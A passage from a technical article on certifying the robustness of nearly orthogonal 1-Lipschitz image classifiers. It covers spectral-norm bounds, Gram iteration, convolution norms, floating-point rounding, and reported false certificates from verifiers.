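and xᵀEx lies between −‖E‖ and ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ ≤ δ for some δ up to 1, every singular value of W therefore lies between √(1 − δ) and √(1 + δ). Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, state this for tall and wide matrices alike. A wide matrix needs WWᵀ − I instead, because its columns cannot be orthonormal.

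δ must be an upper bound on the spectral norm of E, but a crude bound is enough. The Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of up to √n, which is 32 at width 1,024. For an orthogonal W of that width, the Frobenius norm is 32 although the spectral norm is 1, but for E the factor multiplies only the small deviation from orthogonality. For example, if ‖E‖ is 0.000003, the Frobenius norm of E is at most 0.0001, and the bound on the layer's norm is √1.0001, or 1.00005. Because E is symmetric, the largest sum of absolute values along a row is also a valid δ.

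‖E‖ can be much larger than a tolerance on the individual entries of E. Suppose a test accepts a matrix of width 1,024 if every entry of WᵀW is within 0.0001 of the corresponding entry of I. If all the errors equal 0.0001, then E scales the vector of equal entries by 1,024 × 0.0001, or 0.1024. The layer's norm is then √1.1024, about 1.05, and the product of the norms of ten such layers is 1.63. If errors of the same size had random signs, ‖E‖ would be only about 0.006 and the layer's norm about 1.003. The test accepts both matrices, so passing it guarantees only that the layer's norm is at most about 1.05.

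### Rounding in the residual's own computation

The program computes WᵀW in rounded arithmetic, so δ needs an allowance for the error. Murray proves a suitable bound. If W has m rows, the computed product differs from the exact one, in the Frobenius norm, by at most

γ‖W‖²_F + a tiny term for underflow, where γ ≤ mu/(1 − mu)

and u is the unit roundoff of the format that the program computes in. For an orthogonal matrix of width 1,024, ‖W‖²_F is 1,024. In float64 the allowance is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible. In float32 it is 0.0625, which alone would raise the bound on the layer to 1.03. A designer should therefore compute the residual in float64 even if the network runs in float32. The conversion adds no error, since float64 can represent every float32 number.

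The remaining steps need less care. Subtracting 1 from a diagonal entry between 0.5 and 2 is exact in floating-point arithmetic. The sum of the squares of about a million entries of E can come out too low by a relative 10⁻¹⁰ or so. To cover this, Murray inflates the sum, then takes the square root and rounds it up. Finally, 1 + δ/2 can replace √(1 + δ) because it is never smaller, and this avoids another square root.

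Verified numerics, a branch of numerical analysis, provides general methods for this kind of bookkeeping. Its main tool is interval arithmetic, which represents each quantity by two floating-point numbers that enclose the true value and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. Siegfried Rump, whose INTLAB toolbox provides interval arithmetic in MATLAB, published rigorous bounds on singular values in 2011.

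The idea behind such bounds is to compute approximate singular vectors by any fast method and then bound how wrong they are. Let the columns of a square matrix V be approximate right singular vectors of W. Suppose that ‖VᵀV − I‖ ≤ α < 1, and that (WV)ᵀ(WV) equals a diagonal matrix D plus an error matrix of norm at most β. If d is the largest entry of D, then

‖W‖ ≤ √((d + β)/(1 − α)).

The inequality holds no matter how V was found, so only α, β and d need rigorous bounds. Setting V = I and D = I gives α = 0, d = 1 and β = δ, which recovers the residual bound. This choice of V works well for a nearly orthogonal matrix. The general form is useful for layers whose singular values differ widely.

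### Gram iteration approaches from above

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for neural networks, also works for matrices that are far from orthogonal. It relies on the facts that the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W and that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

1. Set G = W.
2. Replace G with its Gram matrix GᵀG, and repeat this k times. Each round squares all the singular values.
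3. Compute the Frobenius norm of G and take its square root k times.

In terms of the singular values σᵢ of W, the result is

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + … + σₙ^p)^(1/p), with p = 2^(k+1).

This quantity is at least the largest singular value for every p. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the result falls towards the norm. The table compares the two iterations on the matrix with singular values 1.1 and 0.9. Power iteration starts from a vector at equal angles to the two principal directions.

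| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0050 | 1.4213 |
| 1 | 1.0422 | 1.2067 |
| 2 | 1.0692 | 1.1255 |
| 3 | 1.0849 | 1.1027 |
| 4 | 1.0929 | 1.1001 |
| 5 | 1.0968 | 1.10000005 |

A Gram round multiplies two matrices, which takes more arithmetic than the two matrix-vector products in a power round, but graphics processors are very good at multiplying matrices. On the random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, ten Gram rounds took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by 0.0007%, while a hundred power rounds took 10 milliseconds and underestimated it by 0.14%.

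Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for the format. The program therefore divides G by its Frobenius norm before each product and records the logarithm of the divisor so it can restore the scale at the end. Delattre and colleagues stress that the result is no longer an upper bound if the scale is not restored.

Any matrix norm with ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ can replace the Frobenius norm in the last step. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) prove in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* that the result is still an upper bound. The largest absolute row sum is one such norm, and it works particularly well for orthogonal layers.

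### Keeping the bound valid in float64

The proof that Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the norm assumes exact arithmetic. Once the iteration has converged, the gap between its bound and the true norm can be smaller than the rounding errors, so the computed value can fall below the true norm.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier avoids floating-point arithmetic by representing every number as an exact fraction. After each round, it cuts the entries to 16 decimal places to stop the fractions from growing, measures what the cut removed, and adds a bound on it to the result. They wrote the program in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification, so the proof covers the program itself. The proof takes as axioms the two facts about norms that Gram iteration relies on.

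The verified bounds were tight. On a network for handwritten digits, the program certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier used to train the network. But computing with exact fractions is slow. Twelve rounds took 20 minutes for a network that classifies small pictures of clothing, and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

Murray keeps the structure of that algorithm but computes the matrix products in float64. Each round has four steps.

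1. Compute the product AᵀA in float64, and check that every entry is finite.
2. Compute c, an upper bound on the product's Frobenius norm, and ξ, an upper bound on the product's rounding error, using the formula given above for the residual.
3. Divide the product by c and round the result to float64. This is the next A. Let t be a bound on the error of this rounding.
4. Record c and the total error of the round, t + ξ/c. The product error is divided by c because it arose before the rescaling.

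After the last round, the program sets s to an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the final A. It then works backwards through the rounds and replaces s each time with an upper bound on

√(c · (s + t + ξ/c)).

To see that this is valid, suppose s is at least the norm of the matrix a round produced. Adding t covers the rounding to float64, multiplying by c undoes the rescaling, and the ξ term covers the error in computing the product. The expression under the root is therefore at least the norm of the exact AᵀA, which is the square of the norm of A before the round. The last root is then at least ‖W‖.

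Murray proved this in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, taking standard properties of spectral norms as axioms. The proof covers every run that passes its checks, and the certifier issues no certificates if any check fails. Unlike the Dafny program, the Python code that computes the bounds is not verified, but Murray tested it against the verified certifier's outputs.

Bounding the layer norms of the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions, and the two sets of bounds agreed to within 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer. Part of the speedup comes from using whichever of WᵀW and WWᵀ is smaller. The network's first layer has 512 outputs and 3,072 inputs, so WWᵀ has 1/36 as many entries as WᵀW.

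Two simpler formulas, the Frobenius norm and a similar closed-form bound, would have been too loose to certify any image for these networks. They overestimated the norms of the hidden layers by a factor of 4 to 16, and the overestimate grew to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ over all layers.

### Choosing a bound for an orthogonal layer

Gram iteration converges fastest when one singular value is larger than the others. Delattre and colleagues prove that if the two largest are equal, each round only halves the remaining excess. In an orthogonal matrix all n singular values equal 1, so the bound after k rounds is n^(1/2^(k+1)). The table gives the bounds for width 1,024. The last row is for a matrix whose residual has Frobenius norm 0.0001.

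| Method | Matrix products | Bound on the norm | Product over ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of W | 0 | 32 | 10¹⁵ |
| Gram iteration, 5 rounds | 5 | 1.114 | 2.95 |
| Gram iteration, 12 rounds | 12 | 1.00085 | 1.0085 |
| Gram iteration, 17 rounds | 17 | 1.00003 | 1.0003 |
| Residual bound | 1 | 1.00005 | 1.0005 |

Five rounds of Gram iteration are plenty for the 2 × 2 example, but they would divide the certified radius of a ten-layer orthogonal network by almost 3. Gram iteration needs 17 rounds to give a tighter bound than the residual gives after one matrix product.

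The bound is loose because the Frobenius norm counts all 1,024 singular values. If we use the largest absolute row sum instead, one Gram round on an orthogonal matrix gives exactly 1, because WᵀW is the identity and each of its rows sums to 1. For a nearly orthogonal matrix, the same round gives at most √(1 + r), where r is the largest absolute row sum of E. The residual bound is therefore the first round of Gram iteration with the row-sum norm in place of the Frobenius norm.

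The two methods can be combined when the residual is not tiny. If independent rounding errors have left a bfloat16 layer of width 1,024 with a norm of about 1.002, its residual E has a Frobenius norm of about 0.07. The residual bound is then 1.034, or 1.40 over ten layers, which is a considerable overestimate. The designer can get a smaller δ by applying Gram iteration to E instead of using its Frobenius norm. Three rounds should bring δ down to about 0.005 and the bound on the layer to about 1.0026, and any looseness still multiplies only the deviation from 1.

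### A convolution's norm belongs to the whole operator

A convolution is a linear map from one stack of images to another, and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of that entire map. Programs often reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and use that matrix's norm instead, but this norm can be far too small. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 becomes a single row of norm 1. Away from the borders, however, the convolution triples the brightness of a constant image.

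The norm of a k × k convolution with stride 1 can be up to k times the norm of its reshaped kernel, because each pixel appears in k² overlapping patches. Multiplying the reshaped kernel's norm by k gives a valid but often loose upper bound.

Writing out the full matrix is practical only for small inputs. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536 and would take up 34 gigabytes in float64. Boissin and colleagues compute the singular values of the full matrix on small inputs and use them to check a faster method for large inputs.

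The faster methods exploit the convolution's structure. Suppose the layer uses circular padding, which treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. A Fourier transform then separates the convolution into one small matrix for each spatial frequency. For an n × n image, the matrix at frequency (u, v) is

D(u, v) = Σ K(a, b) · e^(−2πi(au + bv)/n),

where the sum runs over the kernel's positions (a, b), and K(a, b) is the matrix of weights from input to output channels at that position. The norm of the convolution is the largest of the norms of these n² matrices. Any method from the previous subsections can bound them, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. A rigorous bound also needs an allowance for rounding in the Fourier transform.

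Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to all frequencies in parallel. On ResNet18, this took 1 to 2 milliseconds per layer, compared with 3 to 18 seconds for singular value decompositions. A modest overestimate in each layer is enough to make a deep network's certificate useless, because the layer bounds are multiplied together. For the 152-layer ResNet, the product of the bounds from Gram iteration was 1.9 times the reference product, which was computed with long power iterations. The product was 84,000 times the reference with Singla and Feizi's method, and about 10⁹⁶ times with a faster closed-form bound.

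### Zero padding

Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros instead of joining its opposite edges. The Fourier transform then no longer separates the layer exactly, but the norm of the circular convolution is still an upper bound on the layer's norm if its period is large enough.

Three steps reproduce the zero-padded layer exactly. The first pads the n × n image with zeros to a square of side n + k − 1, which leaves its length as a vector unchanged. The second applies the circular convolution to this larger square, where the added zeros are wide enough to keep opposite edges of the image from affecting each other. The third crops the result to the size of the layer's output, which cannot increase its length. The layer's norm is therefore at most that of the circular convolution on the larger square.

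The circular norm at the original size n isn't always an upper bound on the layer's true norm. Consider a layer that subtracts the next value in a sequence from each value. On a circular sequence, its effect is strongest when the values alternate, as in 1, −1, 1, −1, whose norm it doubles. Values can't alternate around a circle of length 3, so the circular norm there is only 1.732. With zero padding, the same layer on three values has norm 1.802. A circle of length n + k − 1, here 4, gives the valid bound 2.

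The effect also occurs in real networks. For one ResNet18 layer, Delattre and colleagues report a circular norm of 4.39, which is below the power-iteration estimate of 4.41 for the zero-padded layer, although they describe their bound as always above that estimate. The difference is less than half a per cent, but an error in this direction is unsafe. Enlarging the Fourier grid by k − 1 would remove the error with almost no extra computation. For very large images, Delattre and colleagues also propose a grid smaller than the image, with a correction factor for the frequencies between grid points.

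In their 2024 paper, Delattre and colleagues avoid the Fourier transform by applying Gram iteration directly to the kernel. Each round convolves the kernel with itself, with enough padding to keep every nonzero term. They then compute the bound from the largest sum of absolute weights for any one channel. The bound does not depend on the image size and holds for zero padding, but the kernel almost doubles in width each round, from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33. For an orthogonal convolution, one round is enough, because the kernel convolved with itself is the identity.

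### Near-isometry from the kernel's residual

The residual of a convolution is also a convolution with a small kernel, so a designer can compute it without choosing an image size. For a layer with M output channels, convolving the kernel with itself and subtracting the identity gives M × M matrices R₁, R₂ and so on, one for each relative position at which two copies of the kernel overlap. A 3 × 3 kernel has 25 such positions with stride 1 and 9 with stride 2. L is the sum of the squares of all the entries in these matrices.

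Achour and colleagues studied L because earlier work had used it as a training penalty, and it was unclear what a small but nonzero value guarantees. They proved that, with circular padding, the Frobenius norm of the full residual is exactly N√L for a layer with N × N outputs, so it grows with the image. They also proved that, with the same padding, the residual's spectral norm is at most √(αL), where α depends on the kernel, the stride and the number of channels, but not on the image size. When M is no more than the number of input channels times the square of the stride, α is M times the number of overlap positions.

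Their example is a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2 and 128 input and output channels, for which √α is about 34. Training commonly reaches L = 10⁻⁶, which limits the residual's norm to at most 0.034 and the layer's norm to at most 1.017. The layer's transpose then shrinks no vector by more than 1.8%. The layer is therefore close to an isometry, a map that preserves lengths, in every direction it doesn't discard.

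A norm of 1.017 is good enough to keep gradients stable in training, but over ten layers the product is 1.18. The bound can be tightened by removing the factor √M. At every frequency, the residual is the sum of the matrices Rⱼ, each multiplied by a complex number of modulus 1, so its norm is at most the sum of their Frobenius norms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(number of positions) · √L. In the example this is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003, so the layer's norm is at most 1.0015. Adding up the computed norms of the Rⱼ directly gives a bound that is at least as good.

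The same bound holds for zero padding, because the argument covers every frequency, not only those on a Fourier grid, and a zero-padded layer's norm is at most that of the same convolution on an infinite plane. The lower bound in the near-isometry result does not carry over. Achour and colleagues prove that, with stride 1 and outputs the same size as the inputs, a zero-padded convolution can be exactly orthogonal only if all its weights outside the kernel's centre are zero. A larger kernel that is orthogonal under circular padding therefore still has norm at most 1 under zero padding, but it loses part of the signal at the image's borders.

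Some layers have a large residual although their norm is 1. ResNet's shortcut connections often use a 1 × 1 kernel with stride 2 and twice as many output channels as input channels. Achour and colleagues prove that no such layer is orthogonal. Such a layer discards three quarters of the pixels, so it cannot preserve all lengths, and it produces too many outputs from the remaining pixels for its rows to be orthonormal. But it applies the same matrix to each remaining pixel. If that matrix has orthonormal columns, the layer's norm is exactly 1, so bounding the matrix's norm gives a tighter bound than using the residual of the whole convolution.

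## Correcting the certificate for the error of all layers

Once every layer has an upper bound on its norm, the product of those bounds can serve as L in the certificate, margin / (√2 · L). If each of N layers has an orthogonality residual of norm at most δ, each layer has norm at most √(1 + δ), so

L ≤ (1 + δ)^(N/2).

| Residual δ per layer | Layers | Bound on L | Radius, compared with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
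| 0.001 | 20 | 1.010 | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.105 | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.64 | 60.8% |

When the sum of the residuals is small, L exceeds 1 by about half that sum. A single layer with a residual of 0.1 raises L about as much as a hundred layers with residuals of 0.001 each, so a designer who wants larger radii should start with the layer that has the largest residual.

### Why most networks stretch less than the product

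The layers' most stretched directions rarely line up, especially with activations in between, as Prach and Lampert (2022) note in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. Suppose one layer has singular values 1.01 and 0.99, and the next has the same singular values but stretches the direction that the first one shrinks. Together they multiply every length by 0.9999, while the product bound is 1.0201. If the errors of 20 layers were independent random matrices with δ = 0.01, L would be about 1.02 by random-matrix theory, compared with a product bound of 1.105.

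The certificate still has to use the product because it must hold for every change to the input within the certified radius, including one an attacker chooses to pass through the stretched directions of all the layers. MaxMin reorders values differently for different inputs, so stretched directions that don't align at one image may align at another. Training may even favour alignment, because stretching the difference between classes increases the margins, which lowers the loss.

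A certificate can use a constant smaller than the product of the layer bounds only if that constant is proved. Semidefinite programming can bound several layers jointly, but *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens et al., 2023) notes that existing solvers do not scale to large problems. For nearly orthogonal layers, a proved constant also could not be much smaller than the product. If no layer has more outputs than inputs and the activation preserves length, every layer keeps at least √(1 − δ) of a gradient's length, so the network's constant is at least (1 − δ)^(N/2). With 20 layers and δ = 0.001, the network's constant lies between 0.990 and 1.010.

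### Kernels built from several factors

The errors also multiply inside a single convolution when its kernel consists of several orthogonalized pieces. In the block convolutions (BCOP) of Li and colleagues, a piece has norm at most 1 if the eigenvalues of its projector P lie between 0 and 1.

An eigenvalue of 1 + d can raise the norm to 1 + 2d. The piece stretches a signal this much if the signal alternates in sign from one position to the next, because the weights 1 + d and −d then reinforce each other. An eigenvalue of −d, which rounding can produce in the directions that P should map to zero, has the same effect. Smooth images contain little of this alternating pattern, but an attacker can add it.

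The program computes P as RRᵀ, so if R has a residual of at most δ, no eigenvalue of P exceeds 1 + δ, apart from rounding. A k × k kernel has 2(k − 1) such pieces and one orthogonal matrix, which gives the bound

(1 + 2δ)^(2(k − 1)) · √(1 + δ).

For a 3 × 3 kernel with a residual of δ = 0.001, the per-layer factor is 1.0085, compared with 1.0005 for a dense layer with the same residual. Over 20 layers, these factors multiply to 1.185 for the convolutional layers and 1.010 for the dense layers.

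The designer can avoid most of this loss in two ways. The first is to assemble the kernel and bound its norm as a whole, which is possible because no activation separates its pieces. This bound accounts for how the stretched directions actually line up. The second is to use the first-order Björck iteration, which keeps the singular values of R at or below 1 except for rounding. An excess of 10⁻⁶ in each eigenvalue then adds up to less than 0.0002 over 20 layers.

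To allow strides, the convolutions in the library of Boissin and colleagues can compose a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose width equals the stride. The second kernel's patches do not overlap, so its norm equals that of the reshaped matrix. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes tests that use the product of the two kernels' bounds. The layers pass at a tolerance of 0.0001 with Björck's iteration, but need 0.05 with the Cholesky method. For twenty layers at the upper end of these tolerances, the products of the layers' bounds would be 1.002 and 2.65, respectively.

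### Enlarging L or dividing the weights

The easiest correction is to use the product of the upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants in the certificate. This shrinks the certified radii but leaves the network, its predictions and its margins unchanged.

Alternatively, the designer can divide each weight matrix by the upper bound on its norm and keep L = 1. ReLU and MaxMin commute with multiplication by a positive number, so if the designer also divides each bias by the product of the divisors up to and including its layer, every score is divided by the product of all the divisors. The predictions stay the same, and the certified radius is the same as with the larger L, because the margins shrink by exactly the factor by which L would have grown. If the biases keep their old values, the network computes a different function, and the designer has to measure its accuracy again.

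Prach and Lampert warn that dividing the layers after training does not work well, because the product of the divisors reduces the output range. Their objection applies to ordinary layers with large norms, but with 20 layers and residuals of 0.001, the range shrinks by only 1%.

The division also rounds, which can push the norm back above 1. Let b be the upper bound on the norm of W, and c the divisor. By the same worst-case bound as for a cast, the stored matrix has norm at most 1 if

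c ≥ b + u‖W‖_F.

The allowance u‖W‖_F, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, is negligible in float32. In bfloat16 at width 1,024, however, dividing the weights of 20 layers by norm bounds that include this allowance could shrink the margins by a factor of more than ten. It is better to leave bfloat16 weights undivided, bound each layer's norm after the cast, and use the product of these bounds as the Lipschitz constant in the certificate.

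### Ending with a Björck step

A first-order Björck step removes the excess, so L does not have to include it. For δ = 0.01, the step leaves every singular value between 0.99996 and 1 in exact arithmetic. Rounding the stored result can still push singular values above 1. In float32 at width 1,024, this adds at most about 0.000002 per layer, or 0.00004 over 20 layers, which the designer still has to include in L. The step also changes the weights slightly, so the designer has to compute the margins again.

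For convolutions, *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) shows that the iteration is exact if the program convolves kernels with each other and keeps every term. But each step then enlarges the kernel, and the first takes it from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7. If the program crops the result back to 3 × 3, it no longer performs the Björck iteration on the layer, and the guarantee on the norm no longer holds.

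Cropping a kernel can increase its norm. The one-dimensional kernel (−0.05, 0.275, 0.55, 0.275, −0.05) has norm 1, which it reaches on a constant signal. Removing the two outer entries raises the norm to 1.1, the sum of the remaining weights. For block convolutions, the designer can avoid this problem by applying the step to the small matrices R before assembling the kernel.

### Almost-Orthogonal Layers

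Prach and Lampert's Almost-Orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) guarantees a norm of at most 1 without orthogonalizing anything and without estimating a norm. Take any matrix P, let M = PᵀP, and let sᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. The layer's weight matrix is P with each column i divided by √sᵢ. (A column of zeros stays zero.)

To see why this works, take a vector v of length 1 and set wᵢ = vᵢ/√sᵢ. The layer maps v to Pw, and

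‖Pw‖² = Σ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ| · (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = Σ sᵢwᵢ² = Σ vᵢ² = 1.

The inequality holds because 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers, and the next step holds because M is symmetric. The argument does not depend on orthogonality, so it applies to any weights that training produces.

If the columns of P are orthogonal, M is diagonal and the rescaling only sets each column's length to 1. The matrix from the earlier examples, with singular values 1.1 and 0.9, has orthogonal columns, so AOL turns it into the exact rotation. Dividing the matrix by its norm instead would leave singular values of 1 and 0.82.

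For a nearly orthogonal matrix, let M = I + E, and let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of E. Then sᵢ is at most 1 + rᵢ, so AOL multiplies column i by at least 1/√(1 + rᵢ), or about 1 − rᵢ/2. However, rᵢ can be up to √n times as large as ‖E‖. If the entries of E behave like independent random numbers, the factor is about 0.4√n, which is 13 at width 1,024. With ‖E‖ = 0.001, AOL then shrinks each layer by 0.6%, although the layer's norm exceeds 1 by at most 0.05%.

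AOL therefore works better as part of the layer during training than as a repair for finished weights. Columns that are not orthogonal reduce the range of the scores, which pushes the optimizer to make them orthogonal. Prach and Lampert inspected one trained convolution and found that most diagonal entries of its M were close to 1 and most others very close to 0. Their largest network certified 64.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255, slightly more than previously published orthogonal networks.

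Araujo and colleagues show that AOL belongs to a wider family of rescalings. If T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, then WT^(−1/2) has norm at most 1. Setting T = ‖W‖²I divides W by its norm, and setting the diagonal entries of T to the row sums sᵢ gives AOL. They prove that AOL's choice brings WT^(−1/2) closest to orthogonal among all T for which T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Diagonal dominance is stricter than the norm bound requires, so better choices of T exist, but finding them requires an optimization that is impractical for large layers.

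For convolutions, Prach and Lampert compute one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself. These factors do not depend on image size and are valid for zero padding. For a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, the designer should rescale the rows using PPᵀ instead, because the columns cannot all be orthogonal and the column version would shrink even a layer whose rows are already orthonormal.

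The table compares the four corrections for 20 layers of width 1,024 with δ = 0.001.

| Correction | Work per layer | Change to the network | Loss of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of bounds in the certificate | one upper bound | none | 1.0% |
| Division by the bound, in float32 | one upper bound, one division | smaller scores, same predictions if the biases shrink too | 1.0% |
| Final Björck step, in float32 | two matrix products, one upper bound | slight, margins need recomputing | below 0.01% |
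| AOL rescaling | one matrix product | slight, margins need recomputing | about 12% for random errors, up to 27% |

The losses in the last two rows exclude any change in the margins caused by the altered weight directions. The AOL row also assumes that the program computes the row sums in float64, rounds them up, and allows for the rounding of the stored matrix.

### Parts of the network that designers overlook

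A product over the orthogonalized layers is not yet a bound for the whole network. Every other operation between the image and the scores contributes a factor too, and some of these factors are far larger than anything that orthogonalization leaves behind. (A faulty activation can also invalidate the product.)

The factor √2 in the certificate assumes that L includes the final layer, which computes the class scores. Some networks use last-layer normalization, which only scales each row of that layer's matrix to length 1. Araujo and colleagues used it for a data set with 100 classes, where the norm of the matrix could still be as high as 10 if all the rows pointed the same way. The certifier then has to apply the finer formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues to every rival class. This formula replaces √2 with the distance between the rows for the predicted class and the rival class. That distance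 can be as large as 2, so √2 can be too small a divisor.

The finer formula also helps when the last layer is nearly orthogonal, because the program can compute the distance between two of that layer's rows directly, with only rounding error. The last layer's norm is then no longer a factor in the product.

A residual block, which adds its input to its output, x + f(x), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of f. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the bound is 2 for one block and 1,024 for ten. Li and colleagues mention halving the sum, which brings the bound for a block back to 1, or to 1.0005 if f has a constant of 1.001. They still leave residual connections out of their networks, because a halved block generally does not preserve the length of gradients.

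Araujo and colleagues use the block x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), which is 1-Lipschitz for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations under the same condition on T. Their proof does not cover MaxMin inside the block. If T is slightly too small, so that (1 + η)T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues but T − WᵀW does, the same argument bounds the Lipschitz constant by 1 + 2η, with the error doubled as it is for the pieces of a block convolution.

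Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 patches has norm ½. This keeps the certificate valid but shrinks the margin unnecessarily. Multiplying the result by 2 gives a norm of exactly 1. Max pooling is also 1-Lipschitz when the patches are separate, but not when they overlap. With 3 × 3 patches and a stride of 2, one pixel can be the maximum of four patches, so a small change to it can change the output by twice as much. Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, reports that max pooling usually leads to low performance in these networks. The usual replacement moves the pixels of each patch into separate channels, which preserves length exactly.

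**Input normalization.** Many programs subtract a mean from the pixel values and divide by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1. Dividing by 0.25 is a linear layer with norm 4, so the designer has to multiply a radius computed from the normalized input by 0.25 to get a radius in pixel values. A stated radius of 0.148 becomes 0.037. If the standard deviations differ between colour channels, only the smallest gives a valid conversion. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by feeding pixel values between 0 and 1 to the network without scaling.

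Batch normalization inside a network has a similar effect. At inference it multiplies each channel by a fixed number that can be well above 1, so Li and colleagues omit it.

### A 20-layer network from residuals to certificates

An invented network for CIFAR-10 has 20 dense layers, with 1,024 values passed from each layer to the next, and MaxMin activations. It has no residual connections or pooling, and its inputs are pixel values from 0 to 1. The designer orthogonalized the weights with a fast polynomial but stopped early, so some singular values are above 1 and others are below, and then computed upper bounds on the residuals of the stored float32 weights.

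| Layers | Residual bound δ | Bound on each norm | Product for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.005 | 1.0025 | 1.0304 |
| 13 to 19 | 0.010 | 1.0050 | 1.0354 |
| 20 (class scores) | 0.006 | 1.0030 | 1.0030 |

The product of the last column gives a corrected L of 1.0701. Certifying a radius of 36/255, or 0.1412, requires a margin of 0.1997 if L = 1, but 0.2137 with the corrected L. The next table applies both thresholds to ten correctly classified images.

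| Margin | Radius with L = 1 | Radius with L = 1.0701 | Certified at 0.1412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.0566 | 0.0529 | neither |
| 0.170 | 0.1202 | 0.1123 | neither |
| 0.201 | 0.1421 | 0.1328 | only with L = 1 |
| 0.207 | 0.1464 | 0.1368 | only with L = 1 |
| 0.213 | 0.1506 | 0.1407 | only with L = 1 |
| 0.216 | 0.1527 | 0.1427 | both |
| 0.260 | 0.1838 | 0.1718 | both |
| 0.330 | 0.2333 | 0.2181 | both |
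| 0.470 | 0.3323 | 0.3106 | both |
| 0.640 | 0.4525 | 0.4229 | both |

The correction removes three of the eight certificates. Those three images may well be robust at this radius, but the designer has no proof of it.

The finer formula for the last layer can restore the certificate of one of these images. Suppose the rows for the two highest classes of the image with margin 0.213 are 1.412 apart, and all other classes score much lower. Its radius is then 0.213/(1.412 × 1.0669) = 0.1414, where 1.0669 is the product for the first 19 layers. This is just large enough to certify the image.

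A final Björck step would reduce L to at most 1.00004 and bring the required margin back to 0.1997. But the margins in the table were computed with the old weights, so the designer has to run the images through the new network before issuing any certificates. The step changes each matrix by up to half its residual, and a typical image has a length of about 28. Even without biases, the changes in all 20 layers together could in theory move a margin by more than 2, though the effect is usually much smaller. AOL would be a poor choice here because it would reduce the margins to about 45% of their size if the entries of the residuals behave like random numbers.

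If the program also divided the pixel values by 0.25, L would be 4.28. Even the image with margin 0.640 would have a radius of 0.106, so none of the ten certificates would hold.

The ten margins exaggerate the loss because so many of them lie close to the threshold. A more realistic estimate comes from Prach and Lampert's largest network, which certified 64.0% of the test images at 36/255 and 56.4% at 72/255. Using L = 1.07 at 36/255 is equivalent to using L = 1 at 38.5/255. If certified accuracy falls linearly between the two published radii, the correction lowers it by about half a percentage point, or some 50 of the 10,000 test images.

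## Rounding while the network runs

The corrected constant in the last example, 1.0701, is valid for the function that the stored weights define in exact arithmetic. The deployed network computes a slightly different function, because the hardware rounds the result of almost every multiplication and addition.

### A rounded layer has no useful Lipschitz constant

A layer that adds a bias of 5 to a single number has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32, neighbouring numbers just above 5 are 2⁻²¹ apart, so the output moves in steps of that size. The input 2⁻²² gives 5, and the next larger float32 number gives 5 + 2⁻²¹. The two inputs are 2⁻⁴⁵ apart, so the rounded layer multiplies their distance by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

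Float32 contains finitely many numbers, so a finite Lipschitz constant always exists, but a radius divided by 17 million is too small to be useful. However, the steps caused by rounding have limited height. If rounding changes the margin by at most e at every input, the computed margins at two inputs a distance ε apart differ by at most √2·L·ε + 2e. A certificate can therefore keep the exact network's Lipschitz constant and subtract a separate allowance for rounding.

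The steps are easy to observe in real networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of a digit image by up to 10⁻⁶ and plotted the change in the scores. No ReLU switched on or off, so the scores would have changed linearly in exact arithmetic, but the computed scores fluctuated erratically.

### False certificates in earlier work

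Jia and Rinard used such fluctuations against MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to certify every robust input. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, found an allowed input with nearly the lowest margin, and tried small random changes to that input. With 64 images and five ways of computing a convolution, they refuted the certificate in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

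CROWN, an incomplete verifier, overestimates how much the scores can change. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so the overestimation prevented false certificates. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from CROWN only by designing the network as well as the input.

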